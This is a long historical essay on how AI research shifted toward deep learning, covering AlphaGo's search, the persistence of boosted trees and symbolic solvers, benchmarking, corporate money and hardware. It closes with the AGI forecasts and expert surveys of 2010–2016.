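Go programs already had a good method in 2015, Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search, in which a program explores possible moves and replies, dates from the earliest days of symbolic AI. The Monte Carlo version, from 2006, judges a position by playing many quick, partly random games from it. But a Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn, and the best programs still played only as well as strong amateurs.

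DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions were. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes their training. A policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier program. A copy then improved by playing against other versions of itself, until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. A value network learned to predict the winner from a single position. Each of its 30 million training positions came from a different game, because an earlier version trained on similar positions from the same games had memorised the results.

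During a match, AlphaGo repeated these steps many thousands of times for each move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the move's average result so far, and u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. On reaching a new position, use the policy network to give a probability to each possible reply.
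3. Judge the position by averaging the value network's prediction with the result of one fast game played to the end.
4. Use this judgement to update Q and N for every move on the path.

AlphaGo then played the move it had visited most. Suppose move A has a Q of 0.55, a P of 0.1 and 9 visits, while move B has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.4 and 3 visits. If u is exactly P/(1 + N), the totals are 0.56 and 0.60, so the search tries B despite its worse results. If B's results don't improve, its total drops below A's after three more visits and the search returns to A.

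AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. *Science* named AlphaGo a runner-up for breakthrough of the year, according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023). In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and no longer simulated fast games to the end, but it kept the tree search.

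### What networks did not replace

Deep learning made much less progress on tables, such as a bank's records of its customers. The usual method for tables is boosted trees, in which a program fits a small decision tree to the data, fits another to the remaining errors, and continues for hundreds of trees. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) reports that 17 of 29 winning entries published in 2015 by the contest website Kaggle used the paper's boosted-tree software, and 11 used deep networks. Convolution exploits the relationship between neighbouring pixels in a photograph, but neighbouring columns in a table, such as income and postcode, may not be related in this way.

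In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found tree-based models still ahead across 45 medium-sized datasets. This lead has since shrunk. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025), Hollmann, Müller and colleagues trained a transformer on millions of artificial tables, and it beat boosted trees on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. On *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of practical datasets, boosted trees were still competitive but no longer clearly the best.

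Researchers also kept using simpler statistical methods. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of scientific papers from 1990 to 2025 for 255 machine learning terms. Of the 4.9 million papers they found, 11% mentioned logistic regression, more than any other technique, while 7% mentioned neural networks and 4% mentioned deep learning. These percentages are for the whole period, and logistic regression's share has fallen since 2016. Logistic regression is appealing partly because medical researchers often want to know how much a factor such as smoking contributes to a disease, which is hard to determine from a deep network's weights.

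Deep learning did not replace logical solvers, because their users need certainty. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. Engineers use such tools to check chip designs, where a neural network that is right 99% of the time would not be reliable enough. Researchers have recently begun to use language models to improve the solvers. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had language model agents rewrite the code of existing SAT solvers, and reported that the rewritten solvers outperformed the winners of that year's solver competition.

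Planning programs, which search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, face more direct competition from language models. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, a respected symbolic planner. GPT-5 did worse when the meaningful names in the problems were replaced with arbitrary ones, a change that doesn't affect LAMA because it uses only the logical structure.

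### Proof checkers and the two readings of hybrids

DeepMind later adapted AlphaGo's design to prove mathematical theorems. Its system, AlphaProof, uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a small, fixed program can check step by step. AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A network proposes a step, Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved, and a tree search decides which line of proof to pursue. Because Lean accepts only valid proofs, the network can train on its accepted proofs without a person grading them.

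At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants had nine hours in total. In 2025 the company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle solved five of that year's six problems, with proofs checked in Lean.

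Supporters of deep learning can count all of these systems as victories for networks. People wrote the rules of Go and Lean, but the networks learned which moves are good, knowledge that symbolic AI had expected experts to supply. AlphaGo Zero learned this without human examples. The 2025 Olympiad strengthens the case, because language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also solved five problems, working in ordinary language without a proof checker.

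In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaGo's success did not show that learning was enough, because its designers had built in the tree search. DeepMind's own tests showed that the search mattered. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185, but its network alone had a rating of only 3,055. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full system.

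Each side is right about a different part of symbolic AI. Its method of acquiring knowledge, having people write down what experts know, lost in Go and mathematics. Explicit rules and search remained useful wherever a problem could be stated exactly in code, as in a board game or a formal proof. The 2025 results suggest that networks may need less help from such tools to find a proof. But people still had to grade the proofs written in ordinary language, whereas Lean could check Aristotle's automatically.

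## Why the field moved so completely

Better scores gave speech and vision researchers a good reason to adopt deep networks, but they don't explain as well why researchers also applied them to problems where other methods were often better. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, point out that deep networks did relatively badly at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning. Many researchers responded by trying to improve the networks.

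Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, measured the shift using 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018. Publications on deep learning rose steeply from 2013, while those on the other main methods stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, a field that pursues one approach and judges it by one standard. The term applies to AI research rather than to science as a whole, where logistic regression has appeared in more papers than neural networks.

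Most vision researchers switched to deep learning within about two years of the 2012 ImageNet contest, and by 2014 nearly all the contest entries were deep networks. Pressures that built up later can't have started this move, although they may have kept it going.

### How scores became the measure of progress

For most of AI's early history, American funders could not reliably tell whether a project was succeeding. A history commissioned by DARPA describes programme managers in the 1980s who lacked the expertise to judge the work and relied partly on how nervous a speaker looked. Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Labs compared its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline", and the field received little money for most of the next 15 years.

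In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would all transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings and have to share their methods, and the team that got the most words right would win the grant. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such statistical models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won easily.

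This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework, or benchmarking. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists its four parts: a precisely stated problem, a shared dataset divided into training and test examples, a formula for the score, and a public ranking. The test examples have to be separate because a program could otherwise get a perfect score by memorising the answers. Many of these principles predate DARPA's use of them. Bill Highleyman set them out in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he sent his data to other researchers by post.

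Benchmarks gave researchers a way to settle disputes that years of argument had not resolved, and vision and language researchers soon adopted them. But accuracy does not measure how many examples or how much computing a method needs, or whether anyone can explain its answers. Koch and Peterson, who interviewed 45 people from across the field's history, argue that once publication depended on record scores, the safest choice was to make a small improvement to the best existing method. After 2012 that method was usually a deep network, so the field narrowed.

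Benchmark competition alone doesn't easily explain the move, because researchers had already been competing on benchmarks for 25 years, and decision trees, Bayesian models, SVMs and neural networks had each been popular at times. Koch and Peterson attribute this variety partly to the small datasets and slow computers of the time, which kept the methods close in accuracy. Reviewers also cared about qualities other than accuracy. Many early papers included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows the advantage of a method that needs only a few. Later papers mostly replaced these curves with tables of final scores.

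Benchmarking made a large lead visible to everyone and gave them a reason to follow the leader, but it did not inherently favour neural networks. The field may have lost something by narrowing, but this is harder to establish because nobody knows what the neglected methods would have achieved with the same attention.

### What happened to researchers who kept their topics

Researchers who had built careers on other methods had to decide whether to change. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) studied 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) or the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), two leading conferences. They tracked these researchers' papers at both conferences from 2003 to 2022.

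Their main measure, persistence, rates how similar a researcher's papers in one year are to that person's earlier papers, on a scale from 0 to 100. A program called SPECTER2, trained on scientific literature, turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, and papers with related content get similar lists. If someone with 12 earlier papers publishes two more, the method picks two of the 12 at random, compares them with the new ones, repeats this 1,000 times and averages the results. It uses equal numbers because comparing a short text with a much longer one tends to make them look less alike. The average score was about 41. A researcher who applied a neural network to a problem they had previously studied with an SVM would count as having moved away from their earlier work.

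To measure impact, Bao and colleagues ranked each paper by citations among all the papers at the same conference that year and averaged the percentiles of each researcher's papers. In simplified form, their model is:

impact = β₁ × persistence + β₂ × persistence × after + controls + researcher + year

Here "after" is 0 before the deep learning shift and 1 from then on. The last two terms are a constant for each researcher, which removes lasting differences between people, such as ability, and a constant for each year, which removes changes that affected everyone. So the model compares a researcher's more persistent years with their less persistent ones. The model also controls for the previous year's results and the number, status and familiarity of co-authors.

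Before the shift, persistence was almost unrelated to impact. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence was associated with impact 1.77 percentile points lower, or about 18 places in the citation ranking of a conference with 1,000 papers. It was also associated with about 0.28 more papers a year, but the difference was already about 0.23 before the shift, so most of that advantage was unrelated to deep learning.

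The citation penalty is small, and the model accounts for only about 3% of the variation in citation impact, compared with 69% of the variation in the number of papers. A version with persistence alone accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in impact. The main estimate is based on only 2,739 of the researchers, because a persistence score requires papers from at least two different years.

Part of the penalty came from the topics, because papers on a fading subject lose citations whoever writes them. When Bao and colleagues compared papers only with others on the same topic, the penalty shrank by about a fifth. In another test, they matched 926 persistent researchers with 926 similar ones who had changed more. The persistent group published 0.84 more papers a year, and its impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who changed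 most may have been those whose skills suited deep learning, in which case others would have gained less by changing.

The citation penalty for persistence was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and then grew, reaching about 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of persistence in 2022. Lost citations therefore can't have pushed vision researchers into switching by 2014, though some may have expected the losses. The most productive researchers and those in long-standing teams tended to change less, which was a sensible choice for anyone whose job depended on the number of papers they published.

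Supporters of deep learning also gained their own conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which LeCun, Bengio and others founded in 2013. Within a few years it ranked alongside NeurIPS and ICML. According to Cardon and colleagues, such conferences had been rejecting papers on neural networks a decade earlier. Bao and colleagues compared the most distinctive words in the three conferences' abstracts and found that the topics of NeurIPS and ICML moved steadily closer to ICLR's. Reviewers may have come to prefer deep learning, or the best papers may by then have been about it, but the study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

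### Companies and the price of taking part

Technology companies offered researchers high salaries, large datasets and powerful computers. Google founded the Google Brain laboratory in 2011 and recruited Andrew Ng and later Hinton from universities. Hinton joined with Krizhevsky and Sutskever in 2013, when Google bought their small company, DNNresearch. Facebook hired LeCun that year to start its own laboratory.

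In 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $600 million, according to press reports cited by Work (2016). By 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Yahoo, Intel and Dropbox had also bought AI companies. Work interviewed 12 researchers for a master's dissertation, *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning*, and one of them compared the popularity of neural networks to finding a hammer in a toolbox "and then hitting everything with it".

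Koch and Peterson argue that large technology companies had good reasons to concentrate on deep learning. The companies already held data on billions of users, and more accurate predictions improved both their services and their advertising. Adding data and computing power was a fairly safe way to improve a network. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that "at least you are guaranteed" some progress this way, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. In 2022 Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion on AI research, while the US government spent a little over $6 billion.

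The companies also made deep learning easier for everyone else. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, both free, carry out backpropagation automatically, so a student can train a network without working out the calculus. Dotan and Milli note that such software helps other methods much less.

Most of this money arrived after the ImageNet result and was largely a response to it, although Google Brain existed before AlexNet and researchers at Microsoft, Google and IBM were already using deep networks for speech. The recruitment of a few famous researchers is weak evidence that salaries changed the methods of thousands of ordinary ones.

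The cost of computation also explains the first few years poorly, because AlexNet ran on two graphics cards sold for video games, which a university group could easily afford. Costs then rose quickly. OpenAI researchers estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every three and a half months after 2012, which is more than a tenfold increase each year. Sevilla and colleagues studied a broader set of systems and found a doubling time of six months, or a fourfold increase each year. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, told Koch and Peterson that training runs had gone from $1 million to $100 million. At that price, few university groups can test a rival method on the same scale, and a company that is still getting results from larger networks has little reason to try.

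### Did the tests and the hardware favour neural networks?

Dotan and Milli question whether a fair comparison was possible. Suppose method A is right 80% of the time after training on 1,000 examples and 85% after a million, while method B is right 60% of the time after 1,000 and 95% after a million. A hospital with 1,000 patient records would do better with A, and a company with a million photographs would do better with B. Deep networks generally behave like B, so researchers who choose to compare methods on very large datasets give networks an advantage.

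Dotan and Milli give the same explanation for why the ImageNet result had so much more influence than the four contests IDSIA's networks had won earlier. ImageNet convinced people that progress would come from larger datasets and more computing power. The older PASCAL VOC contest had 19,737 images in 2010, while ImageNet's had more than 1.4 million.

Adopting deep learning then meant accepting its drawbacks. The need for expensive computers favours rich companies, collecting data about people threatens their privacy, and training large networks uses a lot of electricity. Adopters also had to put accuracy ahead of being able to explain a decision, which is usually easier with a decision tree or an SVM.

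Dotan and Milli are right that no experiment can determine how much privacy or electricity an extra point of accuracy is worth. But supporters of deep learning did not design ImageNet, the test that made their reputation. Fei-Fei Li built it with hardly any thought of neural networks, a sceptic suggested it to Hinton, and the losing teams had accepted its rules. The Switchboard results in speech recognition also showed that neural networks did not always need more data than their rivals.

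In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Graphics cards happened to suit neural networks, while an idea that needed a different kind of chip had much less chance of being shown to work.

Spiking networks are a plausible example. Their units, much like neurons in the brain, respond only when their inputs change, which saves energy. Researchers have proposed them since the 1990s, but *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that they never became popular, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

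The same paper contains a case that hardware can't explain. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a function to the sum, giving f(Σ wᵢxᵢ). In a biological neuron, the branches that receive signals transform each input separately before the inputs are added, which is closer to f(Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ)). Programmers could often make this change in one line of code, yet few have done so. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that researchers mostly use whatever performs well and care little whether it resembles the brain.

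Hooker's argument is also less convincing for kernel machines. Researchers had trained SVMs on graphics cards by 2008, and standard kernel machines would have scaled poorly on any hardware because they have to compare every pair of training examples.

### The case that deep learning simply worked better

LeCun gave a blunt version of this reply in 2017. In a speech accepting a NeurIPS prize for earlier work on training SVMs efficiently, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht had compared deep learning to "alchemy" because nobody understood why it worked. LeCun answered that it made no sense to ignore methods that work better just because theory can't explain them yet. He compared doing so to searching for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else. He had made much the same complaint about convexity ten years earlier, when the field's standards still favoured his opponents.

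This reply depends on the gains being real, and not just the result of years of practice on the same test images. Freiesleben and Zezulka review several relevant studies of ImageNet. In one, researchers collected new test images by the original procedure. Existing models did about 11% to 14% worse on them, but their ranking stayed the same. In another, 16 models ranked in almost the same order on other image collections as on ImageNet. In a third, six designs that had improved results on ImageNet brought similar improvements when trained on a deliberately different dataset.

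ImageNet was therefore a good guide to which model was better, but not to how often a model would be wrong on other pictures. These studies mostly compared neural networks with one another, so the better evidence against the older methods is that networks also beat them in speech recognition and translation, where the data and measures of success were different.

The public contests were also open to anyone, and a team using hand-engineered features did respectably on ImageNet in 2013. People kept using older methods where they worked better, such as boosted trees for tabular data. Koch and Peterson's own publication counts show that work on the other methods stopped growing but did not collapse. If benchmarks and companies had driven out good alternatives, the fall would probably have been sharper.

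This freedom is less useful now than it was in 2012. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains in *Position*, an ICML paper, that reviewers now expect large models and exhaustive tests, which makes it hard for a small group to publish a simple idea. This is one researcher's opinion, with no data on rejected papers, but the rising cost of training makes it believable. A method can now lose out because nobody will pay to test it at the size where deep networks do best.

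When the switch began, researchers needed only a couple of graphics cards to take up deep learning. Better results are therefore probably the main reason the move began, and shared benchmarks a large part of why it was so fast. Citations, company money and the cost of computing had their greatest effects later, and do more to explain why so few researchers have since put much effort into other approaches.

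### Was it a paradigm shift?

Bao and colleagues use this term, which comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. Kuhn argued that scientists spend most of their time on "normal science", extending a shared framework. Results that don't fit gradually accumulate until they cause a crisis, and a new framework replaces the old one. In its narrowest sense, a paradigm is an exemplar, a solved problem that other researchers take as a model for their own work.

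AlexNet fits Thomas Kuhn's narrow sense of a paradigm well. Researchers in other fields took it as a sign that deep networks would work on their problems too, often before anyone had shown that they did. Much of the later work made small, steady gains on benchmarks, which also looks like what Kuhn called normal science. When a network failed, its supporters tended to blame the settings, the data or a lack of computing power. Dotan and Milli compare this to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of how scientists protect the core of a theory by revising the assumptions around it.

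But a neural network is a tool for making predictions, not a theory about the world, so other parts of Kuhn's account are hard to apply. He held that rival paradigms are incommensurable, meaning there is no neutral way to compare them. Their supporters use the same words differently, observe different things, and disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a good solution. Dotan and Milli think that only the disagreement about problems and solutions applies to machine learning. Even that is hard to find in the 2012 contest, where the teams from Toronto, Tokyo and Oxford all used the same images, labels and scoring method. Researchers disagreed more about standards before the contest, when those working on SVMs wanted convexity, and after it, when critics wanted explanations and lower energy use.

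Progress on ImageNet had slowed by 2011, but hand-engineered systems were still improving in 2013, so the field was not in much of a crisis either. The change was also too quick to fit Planck's principle, which holds that a new theory wins mainly because a younger generation replaces its opponents. Many of the researchers who lost the 2012 ImageNet competition changed methods. The Oxford group was still extending its Fisher vectors in 2013, but by 2014 it had built a 16-layer convolutional network that became one of the most widely used in the field.

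## The return of AGI predictions, 2010–2019

Most of the researchers who took up deep networks after 2012 wanted to recognise speech or label photographs, and had no plans to build a machine with general intelligence. A small community outside the mainstream still had that goal. Deep learning gave this community evidence, money and a much larger audience, and by 2016 researchers and journalists were again arguing about when AGI would arrive.

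### A fringe aim and its name

In 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark 50 years since the workshop where AI got its name. The organisers asked when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 41% chose more than 50 years and another 41% chose never. The philosophers Müller and Bostrom published these results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where they described the researchers who still pursued general AI directly as "a small minority".

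The physicist Mark Gubrud was probably the first to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence", in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence. He was writing about the arms race that such machines might start. The AI researchers who later popularized the term did not know of his paper.

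Shane Legg, a young AI researcher, suggested the same phrase in about 2002. His former employer Ben Goertzel was editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and thought its provisional title, "Real AI", would be too controversial. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he didn't love Legg's suggestion but liked the alternatives less. The obvious alternative, "strong AI", implied that existing programs were weak, and philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitable program would really have a mind.

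About 40 researchers attended the first AGI workshop in 2006, according to Wang (2007) in *Artificial General Intelligence*. Mainstream AI researchers did not share their outlook, so they started their own conferences in 2008 and their own journal in 2009. They agreed that intelligence should be studied as a whole, but not on what AGI was or how to build it, and many of their projects had little to do with neural networks.

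### DeepMind and Legg's date

Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and in 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. The company aimed to build AGI and use it to solve other problems. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found the idea "completely bonkers".

In 1999, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Shane Legg had concluded that machines would reach roughly human level in the late 2020s. Ten years later he expressed this as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and falls slowly, with a most likely year of 2025 and an average of 2028. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a 2009 blog post, gives his 90% range as 2018 to 2036. In a 2011 interview, he put the chance at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He had apparently become less sure that it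 would happen by the 2030s, though the middle of his forecast had hardly moved.

Legg's reasoning relied partly on a forecast of computer speeds that proved too optimistic. He expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be common by 2020, but no machine on the standard ranking of supercomputers reached that speed until 2022.

At the end of 2011 he added a nearer-term prediction of an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and would solve simple new problems. The closest match was probably DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, about two and a half years late. Gato's single network could caption pictures, hold conversations, play Atari games and control a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

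When asked what would convince him that AGI was within five years, Legg said that a machine would be "getting close" if it learned a wide range of games from raw input and transferred its understanding between them. DeepMind's Atari agent soon learned a wide range of games from raw input, but it did not transfer its understanding between them, since each game needed a newly trained network.

Legg told TIME that Hinton and Bengio thought his date of 2028 was "pretty crazy" until 2023. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that his even chance now refers to a system that can do the mental tasks most people can do. He expects one that covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories, three to six years later. He has kept the date, but it now applies to the easier of two targets that his earlier forecasts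 did not separate.

### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaires in November 2012, a month after the workshop at which AlexNet's designers presented their result. They counted a machine as HLMI if it could match a typical person in most professions. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. The medians were:

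| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

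Over two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that the two pollsters had organised or hosted, and the AGI enthusiasts alone supplied 42%. The overall estimate of an even chance by 2040 is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general thought. Muehlhauser considered that, of all the groups surveyed up to 2016, only the most cited authors had been selected in a reasonably objective way. Their median estimate was 2050, but only 29 of them answered.

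The people who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire may have been the ones who doubted AGI predictions. Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who had criticised the early forecasts, replied that the questionnaire was biased and showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had not answered and got three more replies, too few to show whether the refusals affected the results.

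Deep learning had not yet changed many minds. When asked which approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents picked cognitive science and 40% picked neural networks, which also ranked below integrated cognitive architectures and algorithms from neuroscience. The survey is a useful baseline because a sizeable minority of specialists, and most of those who replied, already expected human-level machines by mid-century for reasons other than deep learning, or perhaps out of habit. Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter estimate seems implausible and a longer one seems overconfident.

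### The argument that deep learning invited

Over the next few years, neural networks gave the optimists a better argument. It has four premises:

1. One learning method works in many different fields.
2. The method improves with more data and computation.
3. Data and computation will keep growing.
4. Human thought requires nothing of a different kind.

If all four are true, bigger networks should eventually do whatever people can do. By 2016 there was good evidence that the method worked on many kinds of problems, including speech, vision, translation and Atari games, and that it improved with size, at least on those tasks. Growth looked likely because companies were now paying for it. The AI scientist Stuart Russell, whom Muehlhauser cites, estimated that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the field began. The claim that human thought requires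 nothing else had the least direct support. Its defenders could point out that the brain is also a network of fairly simple units that learns.

The argument gives much better support for predicting AGI eventually than for predicting it soon. If halving a system's error takes ten times the computation, reducing the error from 16% to 1% takes four halvings, or 10,000 times the computation. That increase would take less than seven years if computation grew fourfold a year, as it did for notable AI systems in the 2010s, but almost 27 years if it doubled every two years. In 2016, nobody had good measurements of how much computation a given improvement would require across a wide range of sizes. These came later, with the scaling laws.

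### Where the critics disagreed

In the *New Yorker* in November 2012, the psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that Hinton had built a better ladder, "but a better ladder doesn't necessarily get you to the moon". This was again a warning against the first-step fallacy, now applied to neural networks. Marcus agreed that deep networks were good at recognising patterns, but thought that language and reasoning also required explicit symbols and some built-in structure. In 2018 he published a list of the networks' weaknesses, including their need for huge numbers of examples and their poor performance on cases unlike those in training.

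Marcus was describing real failures, but his opponents could reply that larger networks would fix them. The networks of 2018 might have failed because they were too small or because they were the wrong kind of machine, and researchers could only find out which by building larger ones.

Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain and then led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, was enthusiastic about deep learning but thought its abilities were narrower than the AGI predictions implied. He wrote in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought, now or in the near future. He pointed out that nearly all the commercial successes learned to turn one kind of input into one kind of output from large numbers of labelled examples. Tasks such as planning a career or running a laboratory don't have that kind of data. Ng also compared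 fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

In a 2017 essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks questioned both the breadth of AI programs' competence and the assumption that exponential growth would continue. When a person correctly labels a photograph of people playing frisbee, we can assume that the person also knows roughly how big a frisbee is and whether anyone can eat it. A program that produces the same label may know none of this, so its performance on one task is poor evidence of wider competence. Brooks illustrated the limits of growth with Apple's iPod, whose memory rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that rate, a similar device would have had about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the top iPhone then had 256. Memory stopped doubling because customers had enough of it. The computation used for AI might stop growing for a similar reason, but only if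 larger models no longer improved enough to justify their cost.

### *Superintelligence*, OpenAI and AlphaGo

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience. Bostrom considered several routes to human-level machines, including copying a brain in software, and his argument did not depend on deep learning. He argued that such machines might soon far surpass people while pursuing goals that people did not share. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking also issued warnings.

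Participants in this debate cited the survey as evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that "AI scientists strongly expect" high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) this century, based on a survey of the most cited AI scientists. It did not make clear that the survey had only 29 respondents.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom's side was misrepresenting the field. He complained that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" (*What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). In March 2016, he asked 193 fellows of the main American AI association when superintelligence would arrive, using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field (MIT Technology Review, 2016). Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next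 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never (AI Impacts, *Etzioni 2016 survey*).

Etzioni took this as evidence that superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review) that his headline could equally have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". Russell was among the respondents who had chosen more than 25 years.

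The two polls don't really conflict. Someone who gave HLMI an even chance by 2050 would expect superintelligence, a much higher bar, to be more than 25 years away in 2016. Etzioni's poll showed that very few senior researchers expected superintelligence soon, but he did not ask for their reasons, so the poll can't show which premise they rejected. The 20 who chose "never" probably doubted more than the pace of growth.

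In December 2015, Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched OpenAI, the second well-funded laboratory to pursue AGI. Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three designers, was its research director. OpenAI began as a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion and promised to develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole. The founders called existing systems impressive but narrow, and said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. OpenAI's 2018 charter made AGI the explicit goal and defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

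AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in March 2016 was the most striking evidence. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs of the time, had guessed that beating a top professional would take perhaps ten more years, but it took two. AI forecasts had a reputation for being too early, yet Coulom, a cautious specialist, had guessed a date that was much too late. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, so the result provides little evidence about tasks without these advantages.

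### The survey of 2016

Two months after that match, Katja Grace and her colleagues began the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NIPS or ICML conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which should have reduced any tendency for enthusiasts to reply more than others. Respondents were broadly similar in seniority and origin to a sample of nonrespondents, but had fewer citations on average.

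Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each set of points and averaged the curves. The combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. This average can hide a lot of disagreement. If one person gives HLMI a 90% chance by some date and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%. Researchers with first degrees from Asia gave a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. Seniority and citations made no clear difference to the forecasts.

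This even-chance date is later than the 2050 given by the most cited authors in 2013, despite deep learning's progress in between. Researchers had not necessarily become more pessimistic, because the two surveys asked different questions. HLMI in the new survey had to cover every task, a much harder standard than the earlier survey's requirement of most professions. Grace's team asked some people for the year by which HLMI had a given chance of arriving, and others for its chance of arriving by a given year. In their regression, those asked for a year gave forecasts about 30% shorter, and Müller and Bostrom had asked only for a year.

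Two-thirds of the respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. The median career was only six years long, so many were comparing two periods within the deep learning boom.

The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) are still hard to grade. A forecast that gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 is not wrong just because 2025 passed without it. Shorter-term predictions about narrower capabilities are a better test of forecasting accuracy.

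### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

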